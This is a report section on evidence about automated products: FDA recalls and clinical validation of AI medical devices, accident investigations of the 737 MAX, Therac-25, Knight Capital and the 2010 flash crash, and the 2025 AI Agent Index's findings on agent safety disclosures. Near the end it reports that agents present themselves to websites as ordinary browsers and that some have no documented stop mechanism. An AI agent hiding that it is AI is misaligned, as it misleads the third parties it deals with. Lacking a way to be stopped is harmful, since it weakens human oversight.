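Recalls are firmer evidence than adverse-event reports because a recall means somebody has decided that the product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3 percent, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices.

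Reuters described this as about twice the recall *rate*, but it concerns only when the recalls happened. A group of products could have few recalls and still have most of them early. Many AI devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of recalls that came early. Another calculation in the study, which allows for this, put the chance of a recall at 3.4 percent in the first year and 8.2 percent over five years, an average of about 1.2 percentage points for each year after the first. Recalls of AI devices are therefore more common in the first year than in later ones, but the comparison with other devices is less certain.

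Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 4.7). However, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker pattern among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 2.6 percent of those with a clinical study, 7.8 percent of those without one and 7.2 percent of those with missing information. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information had a 39 percent higher estimated hazard of recall, but the confidence interval ran from 16 percent lower to 252 percent higher. Testing on patients probably catches some faults before release, but companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

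The same study found recalls for 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of standalone software. Hardware may explain some of this gap between AI added to machines and new AI programs, because a machine has more parts that can fail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls of AI devices for low battery life, a cracking probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A software company can also correct some faults with an update that it never labels a recall.

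In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues attributed 75 of 162 AI-device recalls (46 percent) to software, compared with 9 percent of recalls for other 510(k) devices. Changes to software caused seven of the 162 (4.3 percent), compared with 0.7 percent for the other devices. The share is higher for AI devices mainly because software problems of every kind cause a larger share of their recalls. Among recalls caused by software, changes account for 9 percent with AI and 8 percent without it. Makers were still investigating the causes of another 37 AI-device recalls.

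### AI devices descended from devices without AI

Many AI devices reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate, that had no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the ancestry of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third went back to a device without AI. The AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, especially in radiology. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 of the 141 immediate predicates of devices cleared in 2024 weren't on the FDA's AI list.

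A predicate without AI can still be a sensible benchmark. If an older program measures heart volume reliably, the FDA can check whether the AI version produces the same measurements. The comparison is less useful if the new version also decides which patients need urgent attention, because the old one has no record on that task. These studies show that the FDA often relies on such comparisons, but not that the resulting devices hurt more people. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI.

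The FDA also has fewer people to judge the comparisons. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. A government spokesman said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

### An eye test without a clinician

IDx-DR, the eye-screening program that went through De Novo review in 2018, is much closer to a novel autonomous product because it decides from photographs alone whether a patient should see an eye specialist. It was an early case. *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* found only 29 devices that the FDA's announcements had described as AI.

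Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published the trial in 2018. At ten primary care sites, they recruited 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Clinic staff took the photographs, and an independent reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 90.7 percent of those without it (its specificity). The targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 percent. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

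In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, IDx-DR would detect about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who don't have it, so roughly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. This accuracy is reasonable for a screening test if the alternative is no test, but the 13 missed patients would be falsely reassured.

Later research examined whether the test reaches people who would otherwise go untested. In a 2024 trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist. This is a large practical benefit, but neither trial measured whether fewer patients lost their sight.

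In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials of outcomes such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they may have missed some that hospitals ran later.

### Did novelty bring more evidence?

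IDx-DR had a larger and more independent test before release than most AI devices get, and De Novo devices seem to come with more evidence. Lin and colleagues found that the public summaries of 11 of 20 De Novo devices (55 percent) reported a safety assessment, compared with 27 percent of 510(k) devices. But the likelihood of a device having adverse-event reports did not differ significantly by approval route. According to Almarie and colleagues, the median review in 2024 took 372 days for De Novo devices and 151 days for 510(k) devices. A longer review isn't necessarily more thorough, and only nine AI devices went through De Novo that year.

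IDx-DR's trial may have had more to do with the system's autonomy than its novelty. No clinician would read the images, so the FDA had to know how often the system was right by itself. When AI assists a surgeon, it is easier to assume that the surgeon will catch its mistakes. Experiments on supervision give reason to doubt this, and if the claims in the two TruDi lawsuits are correct, the surgeons in those cases did not catch the system's mistakes.

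Devices authorized through the FDA's De Novo route aren't always autonomous. In July 2026 the FDA used that route to authorize TESSA, a navigation system for joint surgery. TESSA uses AI to build a model of the patient's anatomy and overlays it on live video (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). Like TruDi, it guides a surgeon who remains in control. An AI navigation aid can therefore be an update to an existing device or a new type of device with its own review.

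De Novo review can also raise the standard for later products. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, it required clinical performance data for the whole category of retinal diagnostic software. EyeArt, a competing system, reached the market through 510(k) in 2020 with its own clinical trial. A company that adds AI to an older kind of device may instead be subject to requirements that the FDA wrote before anyone expected the device to use AI.

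## What accident investigations found in aviation, radiotherapy and trading

Crash counts and adverse-event reports can suggest that a product has become more dangerous, but they rarely show how. An investigator starts from one failure and traces it back through the product's design, its approval and the people who used it. Investigators have done this in detail for three products that engineers had changed or rebuilt from earlier versions: an airliner, a radiotherapy machine and a stock-trading system. They have also investigated a market crash this way, though no single product had changed.

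### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which altered its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Without MCAS, the airplane might not have met federal standards for how the control column should feel to the pilot in such conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated without a command from the pilot, and only when the pilot was flying by hand.

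The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how MCAS had developed. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company found that the airplane also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum amount MCAS could move it at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

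The high-speed version of MCAS activated only when there were both a high angle of attack and strong g-forces. An airplane approaching a stall at low speed doesn't generate strong g-forces, so Boeing dropped that condition. After that change, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS, because the system used only one of the MAX's two sensors on each flight.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction, and assumed they would recognize the problem within one second and respond correctly within three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot did nothing, MCAS would run for about nine seconds and reach the full 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement but the sensor reading was still wrong, MCAS would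 start again five seconds later.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and two colleagues found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the failure.

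The review team also questioned a figure in Boeing's safety calculation. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability had to be no more than one in 10 million. The analysis included a one-in-1,000 chance that the airplane would be flying in certain unusual conditions at the time, which allowed the system itself a failure probability of one in 10,000. The team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and shouldn't be used to calculate how reliable a system had to be.

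Both crews had to deal with several problems at once, because the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that drives the stabilizer, as the emergency instructions issued after the first crash required, but then couldn't turn the hand wheel that replaces it. The wheel becomes harder to turn at high speed and when the stabilizer is far out of position. Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce that resistance.

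The same Lion Air airplane had developed the fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit that night, and the crew switched off the motor and reached Jakarta safely. Their maintenance entry didn't mention that they had needed to switch it off, and the airplane took off again the next morning.

### How the certification divided up the problem

The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967, so the review covered only the changes and the areas they affected. Boeing listed 12 significant changes, including new engines, winglets and a longer nose landing gear. Boeing included MCAS under "System revisions" and didn't give it a separate entry, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by five experts the US transportation secretary appointed to review the FAA's certification process.

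The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous generation of 737s. MCAS relied on the sensors but didn't affect them, so nobody had to assess them again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine areas "affecting a change" as well as those affected by it. Any review trigger that covers only what a change affects, and not what the change depends on, has the same weakness.

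The FAA knew something about MCAS, but Boeing described it piecemeal in revisions of older documents, which reached separate groups within the agency. Boeing didn't update some of the documents after it extended MCAS to low speeds. MCAS also disappeared from the draft of the pilots' manual, which left the FAA group that assessed training needs without complete information about the system. The review team believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

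The FAA had also delegated much of the work to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw the unit. The agency at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later passed them to Boeing's unit.

The Special Committee took a more favorable view of the process than the international team did.

| Question | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Special Committee |
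|---|---|---|
| Did Boeing and the FAA follow the certification procedure? | Yes, in choosing an amended certificate and the standards to apply | Yes |
| Did the FAA know enough about MCAS? | No | It reviewed and flight-tested MCAS, though some communication was fragmented |
| Was it sound to delegate work to Boeing? | Delegation can be safe, but the FAA was too little involved and Boeing's staff showed signs of undue pressure | Yes, delegation is appropriate and effective |
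| Would a completely new certificate have helped? | The FAA needs criteria for when an old design should require one | No, according to the experts it interviewed |

The committee's answer to the last question is partly convincing. MCAS was new, so the review of changes already covered it. Certifying the rest of the airplane again wouldn't have corrected documents that left out the low-speed version. But a new certificate would have brought the sensors under review. It would also have raised the question of the crew-alerting system, which didn't meet every part of the latest standard.

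The two groups also had different kinds of access. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative, and its instructions excluded a technical evaluation of the aircraft. It interviewed FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification, among others. The international team spent two weeks studying Boeing's certification documents, so it is the better source on what the FAA could have learned from them. But it had only about five months, and its members didn't have to agree on their recommendations.

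In January 2021, after both groups had reported, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The admission weakens the committee's finding of good-faith compliance, but the problem with the procedure remains, because an honest company could have followed it and still left the sensors out of its review. The two groups agreed that the FAA should look harder at the combined effect of many changes and at how crews would cope with them.

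### A radiotherapy machine that lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and is based on lawsuits, letters and government files. The account is incomplete because no official body ever investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*.

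The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over a wide enough area to be safe. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received it almost directly.

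Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience. They could work without the computer and kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from turning on when something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and left out many of those interlocks, relying on the software to make the same checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from the earlier models.

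AECL apparently left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion but didn't justify the figure.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment and typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54," which the manual didn't explain. The screen indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed a key to continue, as operators routinely did.

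The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation); his doctors had prescribed 180. He died five months later.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. After she entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed most changes made during that time. If she corrected the mode from X-rays to electrons within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

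A second patient suffered the same accident at Tyler three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the bug. Leveson and Turner described it as a nuisance on that machine, because the hardware kept the beam from turning on. Years of safe use had therefore given very little evidence about whether the software was safe without that hardware.

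### Why the overdoses continued

By the time of the first Tyler accident, patients in Georgia, Ontario and Washington State had already suffered overdoses. After the Ontario accident, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, but it suspected a faulty switch, modified it and said that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. When the hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient's burns, AECL replied that the machine couldn't have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Staff at the hospital believed AECL partly because of the claimed improvement.

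Each hospital knew only about its own patients, and operators had become used to harmless error messages. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

In January 1987 a different bug caused another patient at Yakima to receive a fatal overdose. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Fixing only the Tyler bug couldn't have prevented this, but an independent hardware interlock could have, and the FDA then insisted on one.

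The Therac-25 reached the American market as substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Only manufacturers and importers had to report accidents to the FDA, which first heard about the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department. Both the review of the machine and the detection of its accidents were therefore poor, although its maker and purpose were familiar.

The Therac-25 doesn't fit neatly into either route, because its software came from older products but the machine was a new design that lacked their physical protection. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a program that has been safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. Decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

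### Disused code at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight updated its order router, an automated system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

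The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

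Knight's programmers also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on to activate the new code. That was safe as long as every server had the new code, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which sent out orders continuously. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

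Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses. Reversing an update is supposed to be easy with a familiar product, but Knight's older version was no longer safe to run because incoming orders now carried a setting that had a different function in that version.

Knight received a warning before trading began at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

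Knight had checks at earlier stages but, despite the market access rule, no adequate control at the router's exit to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that had a $2 million limit but wasn't connected to any control that could stop trading. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

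The SEC found that Knight's reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

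Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, so it also had the strongest reason to prevent it. Because of Knight's orders, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points before quickly recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together and, in their preliminary report, found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, as Compliance Week reported.

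The official explanation, published that September, begins with an investment firm setting out to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 index to protect itself against a fall in share prices. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) noted that the contracts were worth over $4 billion and that investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. The firm used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

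That afternoon, heavy trading was not a sign that the market could absorb more sales. It usually is, which is why the rule sounds cautious. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. Each resale added to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If rapid resale raised the volume to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, although no one wanted to hold more contracts than before.

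Traders exploiting price differences between markets spread the fall from futures to shares. Many automated traders paused when prices moved too sharply, which was prudent for each firm but removed buyers when they were most needed. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The fall in futures ended after the exchange's safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

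In this account, every program did roughly what its owner intended and no firm had to break a rule. A regulator could have tested each program separately and approved it. The hazard came from the combination of programs, as with the two hospital systems that Schnurr described.

### The dispute over what caused it

The exchange operator, CME Group, objected the day after the official report appeared. It said that the firm's orders made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program was running, and that more than half of the program's sales came as prices were recovering. The official figures are consistent with the small share, since selling 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume implies total trading of more than 800,000. But a small share can still move prices if most of the other trading is computers reselling contracts to one another.

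In a 2017 Journal of Finance article, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used detailed trading records to show that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is evidence that their programs didn't malfunction or suddenly start trading in a way that harmed the market, but it doesn't show whether their normal trading made the fall worse.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal because it creates a false impression of supply. The CFTC, which hadn't mentioned him in the 2010 report, now said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but it is unclear how much his orders contributed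 to the crash, since he used the same tactic on many days when no crash followed.

If Sarao's orders did contribute to the 2010 flash crash, at least one participant was breaking the rules and the official account was incomplete. But none of these explanations depends on an old product gaining a new function, so the flash crash is a strong reason not to attribute every automation failure to a product's history.

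### What the four cases have in common

| Case | What was inherited | What changed | Who could have seen the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Sensors, crew alerts and assumptions about pilots | MCAS gained more power over the tail | Boeing's engineers; the FAA, if it had received a full description |
| Therac-25 | Software from earlier models | Software replaced hardware interlocks | AECL, which received reports from several hospitals |
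| Knight Capital | A disused function and its on-switch | New code reached seven of eight servers | A second technician; staff who received the emails |
| Flash crash | No particular component | Trading conditions that afternoon | Exchanges and regulators, which could look across firms |

In the airliner, the radiotherapy machine and the trading system, an inherited part had seemed safe because something around it limited the damage it could do. The Therac-20's interlocks blocked the beam, and Power Peg originally had a counter to stop it. On earlier 737s, a false angle-of-attack reading could not move the tail to a comparable degree. Engineers later changed what surrounded each part but continued to trust the part itself.

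The Knight and Boeing cases qualify the argument that familiar products are safer because people understand them. Knight knew its router well, and Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, but that experience helped least with how old and new parts interacted. At Knight, the interaction occurred because one server was missing a copy of a file.

A new product would avoid some of these hidden dependencies, but not all the failures. The Therac-25 would still have been dangerous with new software if AECL had relied on that software alone. A new airplane could also have a system that depends on a single sensor.

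The clues look clearer now than they did at the time. Knight's staff presumably received many automated emails that meant nothing, and AECL's engineers had tested the machine without seeing a fault. Still, somebody often had the evidence without knowing what it meant. Borger had the blown fuses, and the Lion Air crew had the experience of the previous night. Only the manufacturer could connect such reports, and AECL told hospitals that there were no others.

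The four cases also suggest that people are a weak last defense against fast automation. Boeing counted on pilots to respond within four seconds, and Knight relied on staff to read a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. The five-second trading halt worked without anyone having to diagnose the problem.

### Aviation's safety record

Accident investigators don't examine the many changes that work. Even if three of the four cases involve inherited parts, that doesn't show that inheriting parts is dangerous, because nearly every complex product has them. If nine in ten automated products contained older components and inheritance had no effect on risk, one would expect about nine in ten accidents to involve such components, which is slightly more than three in four. The investigations show how a change can go wrong, but finding out how often this happens would require examining similar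 changes that caused no harm.

Aircraft makers often amend the certificates of existing models. Airbus had amended the certificate for its A320 family 43 times by 2020, compared with 13 times for the 737. According to the Special Committee, MCAS was an extension of an automatic trim system that had flown safely for 200 million hours. That record gave false comfort about MCAS, but it also shows that the earlier system worked safely.

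Airline passenger deaths have become much rarer as airplanes have become more automated. The committee reported that the fatality rate for US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. About a billion passengers fly in the United States each year, so the earlier rate would now mean roughly 800 deaths a year, and the later one about six.

The comparison exaggerates the trend because 1996 was an unusually bad year, in which the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes alone killed 340 people. The figures also exclude both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, and end before the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67. Worldwide, airliners had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

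The committee attributed the improvement in safety to training, procedures and oversight as well as technology, all of which changed together. It also noted that the current generation of highly automated airliners has a significantly better safety record than earlier generations. Most of those airliners still had two trained pilots, a regulator that approved design changes and investigators who studied the crashes, so their record is good evidence for automation with that support but much weaker evidence for automation in products that have none of it.

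## Safety disclosures and incidents of built-in and standalone software agents

Airliners have a regulator that approves their designs and investigators who study their crashes, but office and consumer software has neither. Outsiders therefore judge software agents mainly by what their makers publish and by the failures that users, security researchers and journalists make public.

### The AI Agent Index

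*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of what companies publish about their agents, and documents 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then compared the list with other directories. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, make changes in other software and adapt to different tasks. In practice, it had to take at least three actions without step-by-step instructions.

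An agent also had to be prominent, for example because its maker was worth at least $1 billion or because people searched for it at least 10,000 times. It had to be available to the public, usable without engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. These conditions excluded specialized products, such as legal agents, and systems that companies use only internally.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields, from price to emergency stop, for each of the Index's 30 agents. Each researcher covered particular kinds of field across agents to keep the standard consistent, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They relied on public information and ran no safety tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23 percent responded, and companies made substantive comments on just four agents.

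The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index was still the latest in June 2026. It doesn't include newer personal agents, such as OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, and mentions OpenClaw only in passing. The previous edition covered 67 systems under different criteria, so comparing the two editions wouldn't show whether disclosure has improved.

The Index rates autonomy on the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is unrelated to the SAE levels for cars. Each level describes the user's role: operator at Level 1, collaborator at Level 2, consultant at Level 3, approver at Level 4 and observer at Level 5. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.

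Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, containment (limits on what the agent can reach), the risks the maker assessed, its safety results, outside testing, benchmarks, a program for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. The figures in the table's fourth column come from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the Index in February 2026, and those in the last column come from the revised paper.

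| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields left blank, February | Safety fields left blank, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 43% | 44% (42 of 96) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 64% | 60% (24 of 40) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use | 63% | 66% (69 of 104) |

Enterprise agents have two ranges of autonomy, one for design and one for use. A business customer first designs the agent, often by arranging steps on a screen. The finished agent may then start by itself whenever an email arrives or a database changes.

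The revision swapped the ranks of browser and enterprise agents. One field changes the browser group's result by 2.5 percentage points, so a few corrections can change which type seems to disclose the least. Chat agents disclosed the most both before and after the revision.

Makers published the least about testing. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a document on a system's risks and evaluations) written for the agent itself.

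Some makers instead cite tests of the underlying model, which often belongs to another company. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that critical behavior also comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory. For example, tests showing that a model reliably refuses to reveal confidential information in conversation wouldn't show whether an agent built on it attaches the wrong file to an email.

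A company may have done safety work even if a safety field is blank. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* notes that Microsoft commissions outside security tests but directs readers to a separate portal for the findings. The Index lists known incidents for only eight agents, so up to 22 of the 135 blank safety fields may be blank because nobody has reported a problem.

A full entry does not guarantee that an agent is safe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its known incident is a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used it. This was misuse by outsiders, a different problem from an agent harming its own user.

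A separate audit of the companies that make AI models also found little disclosure. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2025 transparency index added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

### Sorting the agents by route

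The Index groups agents by how people use them, so the division below into built-in and standalone agents is this report's own. An agent counts as built-in if its maker added it to software that customers already used for another purpose.

| Group | Agents | With known incidents | Without a documented way to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in (5) | Microsoft Copilot Agents, Salesforce Agentforce, SAP Joule, ServiceNow AI Agents, HubSpot Breeze | 2 | 1 |
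| Unclear (3) | Glean, n8n, Zapier | 0 | 1 |
| Standalone (22) | All 12 chat and 5 browser agents; Browser Use, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx Orchestrate, OpenAI's Agent Builder, Writer's Action Agent | 6 | 2 |

Glean, n8n and Zapier are hard to classify because they sold software for searching or connecting other companies' programs before they offered agents. ChatGPT and Perplexity also gained the ability to act after launch, but they count as standalone because the AI was the product from the start. The new browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, could arguably go in either group, since a browser is a familiar product.

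Two of the five built-in agents (40 percent) have known incidents, compared with 27 percent of the standalone agents. If only one built-in agent had a known incident, the built-in figure would be 20 percent, lower than the standalone one, so this difference is no evidence that either kind is safer.

Comparing disclosures is only slightly more informative. All five built-in agents belong to the enterprise category, where makers left 66 percent of the safety fields blank. The 17 chat and browser agents are all standalone, and their makers left 49 percent blank. This suggests that makers disclose less about built-in agents, but eight of the 13 enterprise agents aren't clearly built-in. Microsoft's entry, with three of eight fields blank, is also more complete than the average for any of the three types.

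How much is disclosed about an agent's safety seems to depend more on its maker than on whether it is built-in or standalone. Among standalone agents, Claude Code had none of its eight safety fields blank, while Manus and Moonshot's Kimi OK Computer each had seven blank. Large AI companies generally reported the most. None of the four agent-specific system cards covers a built-in agent, probably because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish system cards for their models.

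Safety disclosures for some built-in agents also include evidence about the product around them. The entry for Copilot Agents is mainly about agents that customers create in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but much of its safety evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the ready-made assistant. Tests of the assistant are useful if both products share protections, but they can't cover an agent that a customer designs later, such as one that approves invoices.

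HubSpot and its customers similarly split responsibility for Breeze, which adds agents to HubSpot's business software. HubSpot supplies the platform but can't foresee every task customers will choose, and customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested its security, but doesn't publish the method or results. Breeze agents ask for approval by default, though those that start automatically can run without it.

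People other than the user may not know that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. If one of these fills in an order form incorrectly, the shop may think a human customer made the mistake. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

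Stopping an agent can also be difficult. The Index found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four others that can run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent at once, which a business might hesitate to do over one suspicious email.

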